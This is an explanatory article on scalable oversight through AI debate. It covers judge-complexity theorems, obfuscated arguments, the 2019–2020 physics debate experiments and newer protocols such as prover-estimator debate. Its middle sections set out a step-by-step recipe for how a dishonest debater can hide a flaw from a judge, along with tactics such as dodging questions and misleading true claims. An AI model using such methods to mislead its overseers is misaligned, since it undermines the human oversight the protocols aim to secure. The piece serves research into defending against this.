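Bob needs log₂ *s* bits to identify a gate, and the judge reads three more bits to check it, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3. If Alice has written that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, the judge sees the error at once. For a circuit with about a million gates (2²⁰, or 1,048,576), the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit.

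The same method can shorten the judging of any other debate. Alice and Bob first hold the debate as usual. Alice then writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a step she got wrong. The judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that the judge needs to read only O(log *n*) bits for every problem in *PSPACE/poly*, where *n* is the length of the question. This class is PSPACE plus extra information of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length. They also proved that no problem outside the class can be judged by reading so few bits.

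They give around 20 bits for a question that is a million bits long. That is the minimum when every bit of the question can matter, since it takes about 20 bits to single out one of a million. The upper limit depends on how complicated the judge's procedure is. If the procedure needs *n*² gates, the formula gives about 43 bits, which is still tiny.

A judge who can make random choices and accepts some risk of error can read even less of the debate. Drucker describes a 1995 result by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor in which the judge reads a constant number of bits of the transcript, however long it is. This doesn't contradict the minimum of about log₂ *n*, because the 1995 result lets the judge read the whole question and counts only bits read from the transcript, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues count bits read from both.

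The measure covers only what the judge reads, and the definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript. In the example with a million gates, Alice writes a million bits so that the judge can read 23. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a debate in which the judge reads ℓ bits never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds, but for 23 bits that still allows more than eight million rounds. So the theorem shows that a judge's time need not limit what debate can check, but not how much the debaters must compute and write. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list more realistic debaters as an open problem.

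### What the theorems assume

In the model that Irving and colleagues offer as an analogy, the judge has limited time but never makes a mistake, and both debaters play optimally.

A single mistake by the judge can decide the debate, because the verdict rests on one small question and the debaters choose which one. Suppose a judge correctly classifies every number from 1 to 100 as prime or not prime, except that she believes 91 is prime, when it is really 7 × 13. If Alice truthfully says there are 25 primes in this range, Bob can keep choosing the part that contains 91 until the judge has to decide about that number, and Alice loses. If Alice falsely says 26 and counts 91 as the extra prime, Bob can't beat her.

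Irving and colleagues worried about a similar weakness in people, who tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, choosing better judges or training them. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one, such as believing that 91 is prime.

Claims about random processes are also hard to check. Suppose Alice simulates a process that involves coin flips and reports 100 heads in a row. This is extremely unlikely, but each flip could plausibly have come up heads, so Bob can't point to a false step. Fixing the random choices in advance would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical AI systems could learn to play the resulting game.

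The theorems also cover only questions whose answers follow from steps the judge can check. A debate could establish that a neural network outputs "buy" for some company, since that is a fact about a computation, but this would not show that buying the shares is a good idea. The debaters would need to argue for that in steps people can judge, and such an argument might not exist.

Brown-Cohen and Irving have a partial answer to this worry. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held but unproven principle, any realistic computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. If so, the AI's reasoning should be expandable into steps that people can judge, with only a polynomial increase in length. This is an argument against a strict cap, but the extra work needed for oversight could still be very large.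 For example, if the expansion squares the number of steps, reasoning that takes the AI a billion steps becomes an argument with a billion billion steps.

Debaters with unlimited computing power could handle an argument of that length and find any flaw in it, but real debaters could not. In the 2018 model, the honest debater may need to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later reduced this to polynomially many for a narrower class of problems. If both debaters are limited to polynomial time and have to write out their arguments in full, the problems debate can solve shrink from PSPACE to the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random choices.

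## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can find

The halving method for counting primes works only if Bob knows the true counts. Barnes and colleagues considered what happens in a counting debate if he doesn't.

Suppose both debaters can count primes exactly in short intervals but can only estimate the count in long ones. They also know the true total for one very long interval, and Alice claims a total eight higher. She splits her claim so that each half is about four higher than the estimate, then splits each half so that each part is about two higher, and so on. Bob's estimates are too rough to tell him which part is wrong, so he has to guess. Ten rounds of splitting divide the range into 1,024 short intervals. If Alice's counts are one too high in eight of these and correct in the rest, Bob's guesses lead to a false count only 0.8% of the time. In the other debates, the judge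 sees a true count at the end and Alice wins with a false total.

Alice has made an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. The theorems about debate avoid this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, which makes the second premise of the case for a capability cap plausible again, that some correct answers have no winning argument. If the judge can't rely on the opponent to find flaws, an unchallenged argument may still be wrong. A judge who therefore distrusts long arguments will also reject correct ones.

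### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

Barnes and colleagues first encountered this problem at OpenAI in 2019, in experiments that used people in place of strong AIs. In each debate, one person argued honestly for the correct answer to a physics question, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a lay judge chose between them. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because debate is supposed to give honesty a systematic advantage, which a small improvement over some baseline would not have shown.

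The researchers took their questions, including those about melting ice, from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. They avoided questions that even the debaters could answer only from observation. For example, they had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what happens, but nobody on the team could easily explain why.

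The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. Barnes and Christiano later accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges were attentive but still found the debate questions hard. But early free-text debates failed too often even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

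The team ran debates, worked out how the dishonest debater was winning, and changed the rules to stop it. Cross-examination was one result. The other changes included these:

| How the dishonest debater gained an advantage | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| It dodged questions and steered the debate away from its weak points. | Both debaters state a few explicit claims, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. |
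| It made true claims that together suggested something false. | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| It kept returning to the same question, so the debate never ended. | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose what to discuss next. |
| It exaggerated how certain it was. | A scoring rule penalises confident mistakes heavily. |

In her interview with Filan on AXRP (2021), Barnes explained that an honest debater can pay several times because it will eventually reach the opponent's mistake and win back what it spent. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps paying and never finds a mistake. But this works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

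One debate was about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes playing both sides. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure. The pressure therefore seemed to be higher in one pipe, so its water should go further. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

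A judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on the judge weighing two large arguments against each other. They wanted the debate to end with one small claim that the judge could decide, because this seemed more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

### A recipe for hiding a flaw

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Their method was roughly this:

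1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of these two steps in the same way, and keep going.

The claims have to sound like ones an honest debater would make and have enough substance that anyone who assumes a false one can use it to support the answer. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has accumulated many false claims it is allowed to assume, which makes the rest of its case easy to argue.

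Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic how this spreads the doubt around. Here "X ⇒ Y" means "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a claim A that has a 50% chance of being true. It then asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The dishonest debater then picks two more such claims, B and C. It supports A with the first two statements below, and A ⇒ F with the last two:

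- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again, exactly one statement is false:

| If A is | and | then the false statement is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

An opponent who can't tell whether A, B and C are true can only say that each statement is 75% likely to be true. Each further round doubles the number of statements, but only one is ever false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and the opponent must concede that any particular one is about 99.9% likely to be true.

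Barnes and Christiano drew real arguments of this kind as trees, in which each claim branches into the claims that support it. They gave examples for questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easier way to find the flaws than to examine every claim in the tree.

The honest arguments were large too. For one question, around 30 claims covered less than half of the honest argument tree. For a question about three icebergs, it took more than 20 claims to reduce just one branch to something a judge could decide.

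The debaters often barely disagreed about the claim at the end of a branch. At most, one was almost 100% sure of it and the other was 96% sure. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect. For example, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater scores higher under a logarithmic scoring rule only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure of the claim, and a layperson will seldom be that sure of a statement about physics.

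There is still little evidence that these arguments work. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written some of the arguments, reviewed them and judged that someone with practice could generally produce them, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also did not report how often obfuscation beat an honest opponent. Its effect was hard to isolate in free-text debates because dishonest debaters had so many other tricks.

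### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a cleaner example. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but when Bob claims that it has no factor below some value X and no factor above X, neither knows which claim is false.

A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and RSA-2048 has exactly one such factor. So Bob only has to consider the range up to the square root, and he chooses X so that the factor seems equally likely to lie on either side of X. If Alice could always tell which side it was on, she could keep halving the range and find the factor after about 1,000 steps. In 2020, nobody was close to being able to factor a number of this size.

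*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which Bob divides the range into many intervals instead of two and claims that each one is empty. He can make the list with little effort, but Alice may have to examine every interval to find his lie.

Alice can offer her own two-step argument, in which she states a lemma and then says it implies that her test is never wrong when it declares a number composite (not prime). Bob can reply as she did to him, that one of the steps must be wrong but he can't say which. However far they expand the two arguments, they end up at a small claim that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The small claim is always correct in Alice's argument and almost always correct in Bob's.

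A judge could probably still tell these two arguments apart, because a mistake in Alice's fairly short proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Bob's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence for her proof, while Alice's failure to find a factor is very weak evidence for his claim. Barnes and Christiano thought the rules could ban arguments like his.

The physics arguments have no such giveaway, because the false steps sound like ordinary physics and honest arguments can be just as long and depend on just as many steps. Barnes said on AXRP that she might become suspicious of an odd approach to a mechanics problem, where arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about mechanical details, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A lay judge is in that position in most subjects. Even experts sometimes miss such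 flaws, and Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Why rejecting these arguments also rejects true ones

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and one is false. If the judge checks 50 different steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the false one is 5%. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950 steps. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough resources for that, an elaborate debate would be unnecessary. Each debater could write out its whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check all of it.

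If the 50 steps are all correct, the judge has learned very little. A judge who began by thinking the argument was equally likely to have no flaw or one flaw would raise the probability of no flaw only from 50% to about 51%.

The judge therefore needs a rule for arguments in which nobody has found a flaw. If the judge accepts them, a debater whose argument has one hidden flaw wins 95% of the time, and training rewards lies. If the judge rejects them, this kind of lie stops working, but so do long, fragile arguments that are correct, because the judge can't tell the two apart.

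The honest debater could escape this if it could convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why it may be unable to:

- The opponent might not have found the flaw.
- The honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found it.
- The honest debater may know, but only from an intuition built up over many examples, which it can't pass on in a debate.

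An argument can be fragile even when each step is easy to understand. Li and colleagues imagine an AI that defends a claim by saying that 50 of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and agree with it. One mistaken paper among the 50 would reverse the majority, so the opponent would have to check them all. The AI may be right about all 50, but a judge who can check only a few papers can't know that. For this reason, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer protocol that rejects arguments that small errors could overturn, including true ones.

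Obfuscation therefore supports the second premise only if the effort available for checking is fixed. In the example with 1,000 steps, someone could check every step and reward the correct answer, so obfuscation imposes an oversight tax rather than a strict capability cap. But if an argument has more steps than anyone could ever check, the distinction matters little in practice.

### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

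Real debaters have limited computing power, so Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI systems would have compact ways of representing problems whose explanations in human terms would be exponentially long. The debaters could then use their understanding to find the disputed part and explain only that part to the judge. Obfuscated arguments made this hope seem too optimistic, because a debater's understanding of a problem may not help it find a flaw in an argument that approaches the problem differently.

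They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with it. In complexity terms, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time (P), the judge can trust only conclusions in *MA*.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited computing power whom nobody can trust, and Arthur is a judge who has polynomial time and can make random choices. Merlin gives Arthur a single written proof, of polynomial length. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if it meets two conditions:

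- When the answer is "yes", some proof makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3.
- When the answer is "no", every proof makes Arthur accept with probability at most 1/3.

Arthur can make the chance of error tiny by repeating the check with new random choices and taking the majority verdict.

This definition does not include an opponent. When the debaters are in P, the judge loses most of what extra rounds and cross-examination added in theory, and can verify roughly what one written proof can establish. A debate may still save the judge a great deal of reading, but it no longer lets the judge trust arguments too long for anyone to write out in full.

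Barnes and Christiano thought people could trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it was wrong. Two kinds of argument meet this condition. Some are small enough, relative to the computation available during training, that a search would find even a single flaw. Others are robust, meaning the conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong. For example, suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false. Whenever the conclusion is wrong, 50 random checks will find a false step more than 99% of the time.

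These arguments can still be far too large for a person to follow alone. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. To supervise an AI that makes such decisions, they said, researchers would have to identify a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what the AI has learned from data. Christiano's proposal, learning the prior, was meant to provide such reasons.

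### Possible ways around the problem

Alice could test whether Bob can do what his argument implies. In the RSA example, he claims to know that each interval contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that she multiply two large primes of her own and show the product to a copy of Bob that has not seen the debate. If the copy says that an interval contains no factor when Alice knows that it does, she can prove to the judge that Bob makes such claims without knowing whether they are true.

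For this to work, Alice needs test questions that she can answer and that Bob can't distinguish from the real one. She can make such questions in this case because large primes are easy to multiply. But the same post gives an example, based on a cryptographic hash function, where it is infeasible to construct even one question with a known answer. Another difficulty, raised in a comment under the post, is that Bob's copy could answer "I don't know". This would count against Bob only if the judge had reason to think the test was about as hard as the original question, and the researchers did not know how to state that condition usefully.

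In 2025, Barnes described two broad reasons for hope. One was that obfuscated arguments might rarely cause trouble in practice. Given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised, her recipe for them might not work for most claims. An obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error thinly over many steps, which may be much harder in most subjects than with prime factors. Honest debaters might also usually have a compact, robust argument for whatever they know. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest side in her physics debates had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

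She also thought exceptions were easy to find. Suppose an AI learns to translate a language from a large collection of untranslated texts. It may know what a sentence means from faint patterns across the whole collection, and have no short argument for its translation. Nobody has measured how common such cases are, and they may be rare. A lie about a translation might also be hard to sustain, since a false meaning for one word could soon lead to contradictions elsewhere.

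Barnes also hoped for a protocol that takes account of what the debaters could notice. When mathematicians read a proof that a primality test works, their concepts let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but they have no similar way to see which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. If a protocol could reliably detect this difference, a judge could accept some of the true but long and fragile arguments that a cautious judge now has to reject, because the debaters would have noticed any flaw. Such a protocol would not help with knowledge for which an AI has no argument that people can understand.

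Irving helped design the newer protocol, but in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He expected the problem to affect other methods of scalable oversight too, including amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. He thought there was a good chance that developers would run into it if they pushed any of these methods past the point where people can reliably supervise the AI.

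In amplification, the problem arises when a person splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. If the person divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 intervals and asks whether each interval contains a prime factor, the model might reasonably answer "probably not" every time. A person who combined those answers would wrongly conclude that RSA-2048 is prime. This can happen without a dishonest opponent, and the person can't always tell a bad decomposition from a good one without going through the whole tree of subquestions.

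Today's models may be too weak for experiments to show how serious the problem is. Irving said that when models debate each other, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours, exchanging dozens or even hundreds of points. He expected a superintelligent model not to have this difficulty, so the absence of obfuscated arguments in short debates between current models is weak evidence of what stronger models would do.

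## Debate protocols for limited debaters and the true arguments they reject

Since 2023, researchers have designed two kinds of debate in which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win, though both exclude some true claims. One kind requires Alice to write out her whole argument, so that Bob can check every step. The other requires Bob only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than to find the flaw.

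### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate* limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. Suppose that answering a question takes a computation of *T* steps, some of which need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study of caffeine has a clear flaw. The simplest version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has almost the same rules as the debate about a circuit. Alice writes out all *T* steps, predicting what a person would say at the steps that need judgement. Bob disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

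The debaters in the circuit example had unlimited computing power. Here, for a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs only O(*T* log *T*) steps, even against an unlimited opponent. If *T* is a million, log₂ *T* is about 20, so the honest debater's work is at most some constant times 20 million steps. The number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* is, so reviewing 10,000 studies takes no more judgements than reviewing ten. Alice has to expand every part of the argument, and Bob has enough computing power to check it all, so she can't hide a flaw in a part that nobody has expanded.

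People often disagree, so another version of the protocol treats human verdicts as partly random. Alice might predict a 75% chance that a reviewer would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Errors too small to notice at any one step can add up over a long computation. The theorem for this version therefore depends on a number *K*. If the probabilities of the human verdicts all shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the judge saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, the number of steps. For a million steps, that square root is 1,000. In the worst case, *K* grows in proportion to *T*. So when human verdicts are uncertain, a computation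 with a large *K* needs many human judgements even if Alice writes out all of it.

The main limitation is that the whole argument must be short enough to write out in steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes software, which would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI may also reach its answer through rules of thumb it learned in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the possibility that justifying such a rule in human terms would take a number of steps comparable to the size of the model's training data. The honest debater's work would still be only slightly more than the length of the written argument, but the argument would be too long to write in practice.

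Alice can write much less if she uses her own shorter steps and expands only the one that Bob disputes. Suppose her reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing everything out would take a million steps, but writing her own steps and expanding one of them takes only 2,000. However, Bob has to know which of the 1,000 steps is wrong, and he can't tell if the argument is obfuscated.

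### Estimating where a flaw might be

In *Prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't do reliably if neither of them can locate a flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. Finding a bug by reading is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from a program's structure where bugs are likely, and ask for tests of those parts. Alice has to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob has doubts about each one.

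Before the debate, the designers choose the number of subclaims in each split (*q*), the number of splits (*d*), and a number ρ (the Greek letter rho) that sets how fragile Alice's arguments may be. In the version of July 2026, the debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false.
2. Bob gives the probability that it is true.
3. A computer draws "true" or "false" at random using Bob's probability. Alice receives a small opening reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if the result matches her answer.
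4. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
5. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
6. The computer draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities disagree with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
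7. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Steps 4 to 7 repeat until there have been *d* splits.
8. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the last subclaim is too high or too low, and a person judges the subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes multiply by ρ each round until the last round is worth up to 1. The growing stakes protect an honest Alice from a Bob who lies at the start and keeps his later probabilities consistent with the lie. Eventually he must either switch to the truth, which contradicts his earlier probability, or face a person's verdict. By then the stakes are high enough that Alice's gain outweighs all her earlier losses.

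In the RSA-2048 example, suppose Alice now claims that the number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that it isn't prime, so he gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his estimate of zero for the main claim, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them.

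Now Alice has to choose a subclaim and bet on it. If she says that 90% is too low, she has a nine in ten chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a one in ten chance of losing 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and the opposite bet does no better. Splitting the range again doesn't help either, because Bob can spread his remaining 10% of doubt over ten smaller ranges. In general, if one of *q* subclaims is false, Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being the false one. Alice also misses the opening reward for answering truthfully that the number isn't prime.

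Other obfuscated arguments are less tidy, but Bob can use the same approach. A weather forecaster can't know whether it will rain tomorrow, but can give probabilities that nobody with the same information can profit from betting against. To prove that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for every combination, look for any test Alice could compute that would tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers, adjust the probabilities to defeat that test, and repeat. This takes a limited number of adjustments, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice.

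Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good Bob exists, but ordinary training would still have to find him. Splits have to be small because the bound on Bob's size grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. The protection against lies holds on average over many questions rather than for each one.

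Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows, as in ordinary debate. Irving confirmed this in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

### What makes an argument stable

An honest Alice can count on a reward only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her decomposition is *stable*. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, and that the errors may be related in any way. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the probability of a wrong verdict on the claim is then never more than ρε. When ρ is low, small chances of error in the answers have little effect on the verdict.

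Suppose 400 out of 600 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them did. To overturn the majority, about 100 of those 400 studies would have to be wrong. If an adversary picks the 100 at random, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ε is 1/4. The verdict is then wrong with probability 1, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in fields such as empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence.

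Suppose a claim is true only if all *q* of its subclaims are true. An adversary can pick one subclaim at random and make it false. Each subclaim then has only a 1/*q* chance of being wrong, but the verdict is certain to be wrong, so ρ is *q*. Similarly, ρ is 50 for a claim that rests on a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99.

The first version of the protocol, from June 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. This caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, which can differ greatly from the conditional probability. For example, if exactly one of ten subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, the tenth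 has a 90% chance of being true on its own, but no chance given that the first nine are true.

The correction also changes what to expect from a good argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post described a stable argument as one where, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. That is possible if the subclaims fail independently. But if they are the only support for the main claim and all fail together 10% of the time, the main claim also fails 10% of the time, however many subclaims there are.

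### The reward for a true but fragile argument

If Alice is honest and her decomposition is ρ-stable, the corrected theorem guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). When a claim rests on three levels of two-thirds majorities, ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, so the guarantee is 1/4⁴, or 1/256 of the stake in the last round.

The guarantee is much smaller for a long proof. Suppose Alice has a correct proof of a million steps, which takes about 20 halvings to reduce to a single step. Each halving splits a claim into two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/2²¹, about one two-millionth. This figure is a calculation from the theorem, not an experimental result.

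The argument in this example is fragile even though its ρ of 2 is lower than the 4 for a two-thirds majority, because fragility depends on how ρ compares with *q*. A majority vote can cover dozens of studies in one split with a ρ of only 4, whereas halving a proof covers two parts at a time with a ρ of 2. The proof therefore takes many more rounds, and the reward shrinks in each.

Suppose Bob falsely claims that the proof contains an error. He says that exactly one half is wrong but that he can't tell which, so he gives each half a 50% chance of being correct. When Alice splits one of the halves, he divides his doubt between the two quarters, and so on. After 20 splits, he gives the last step only about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. A person confirms that the step is correct, and Alice wins about one millionth. If Bob had honestly agreed with her at the start, she would have received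 half that amount as her opening reward. Lying therefore reduced his reward by only about one part in two million.

An honest Bob should give the same probabilities if the proof did contain one hidden flaw, so the protocol can barely distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that developers would need on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful training signal. For this proof, that is about a million debates, or one for each step.

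Bob may also need a great deal of computation. His margin of error has to be smaller than the reward for honesty, or lying could be rewarded as well as telling the truth. The bound on his size grows with the inverse square of that margin, which contributes a factor of more than four trillion for the million-step proof. A cleverer Bob might need much less, since this is only an upper bound.

In theory, the protocol does not exclude any decomposition. A claim with *q* subclaims can never have a ρ above *q*, so designers could set ρ equal to *q* and accept the tiny rewards. In practice they have to choose a lower value, and a true claim fails if every decomposition the AI can find is less stable than that value allows. This acts as a capability cap for a given budget, but with an unlimited budget it would only be an oversight tax.

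Alice can defend a claim that has even one stable decomposition, as long as she can find it and knows the answers to its subclaims. Training should push her towards it, because she would lose on average with unstable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't accurately judge some problems even when both debaters know the correct answer.

### Safe but less useful

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by pointing out that only completeness depends on it. If Alice lies, Bob can still beat her on average, however unstable her argument is, so the requirement makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. They also think people should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise human judgements and would fail if a few were slightly off. For mathematics, where arguments do depend on every step, they suggest that debaters could write proofs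 that software such as Lean can check, and use prover-estimator debate only for the rest.

This would handle the million-step proof, but not fragile arguments that nobody can formalise. Many claims of practical interest are true only if every part holds, such as the claim that no clause in a contract will harm the client. Doubly-efficient debate can handle these if Alice can write out the whole argument. Neither protocol can handle claims whose arguments are too long to write out and too fragile to judge from a few samples.

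UK AISI sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has trained with prover-estimator debate. The protocol returns no answer when a question has no stable argument, so the sketch treats the protocol as safe for all questions but useful only for those with stable arguments. According to the sketch, the protocol would not be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions lacked stable arguments.

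The sketch also needs stability to argue that debate gives the same answers as a full examination of every argument and counterargument. UK AISI was not yet sure how to support this and left the space for evidence blank. It suggested that later protocols might aim for honesty rather than correctness, or turn an unstable computation into a stable one that gives nearly the same answers.

Safety also depends on other assumptions. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so UK AISI worried that a debater might make an invalid argument look valid by defining a term differently in different subclaims. Rejecting unstable arguments would not necessarily prevent this failure of soundness.

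In comments on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post that introduced the problem. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, meaning how to accept the honest arguments among those that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed.

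Before the correction, she described the original definition as requiring a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which rules out any argument where errors accumulate. The new definition is less strict because it lets errors grow by a factor of ρ. For example, a 32-step proof takes five splits and keeps a guaranteed reward of 1/64.

But that guarantee assumes a reliable judge. Suppose Bob falsely disputes a true argument with 128 steps that must all be correct. After seven splits, he gives the last step a 99.2% chance of being correct. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, Alice will on average lose the bet that Bob's probability was too low. In the physics debates, lay judges were seldom that sure. So Barnes's objection still applies to arguments of ordinary length when the judges are fallible.

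Adding evidence can make an argument more stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that a claim has a stable argument, as they then defined it, whenever it rests on enough independent pieces of evidence. Their construction takes majority votes, much as John von Neumann did to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They were less sure that people could recognise independence. A judge given three pieces of evidence, for example, may not be able to tell whether all three could be wrong for the same reason.

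### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim on which to continue or shows that her decomposition is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses.

Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers on a subject are correct and support her. If most of the papers don't meet that description, she must have described at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds she listed, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of hitting a false one. This 1/4 is 1/ρ, and Li and colleagues also show how to calculate Bob's best probabilities for other kinds of decomposition.

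Over *d* splits, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. If a claim rests on 99 papers, each paper on 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece on 99 more, there are 970,299 items at the bottom. If Alice lies about having a two-thirds majority at every level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in one debate, and less than a 1% chance of missing the lie in all of 300 debates. By contrast, if a million-step proof has one hidden flaw, his chance of finding it in each debate is about one in a million.

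The new protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this to make training less stable.

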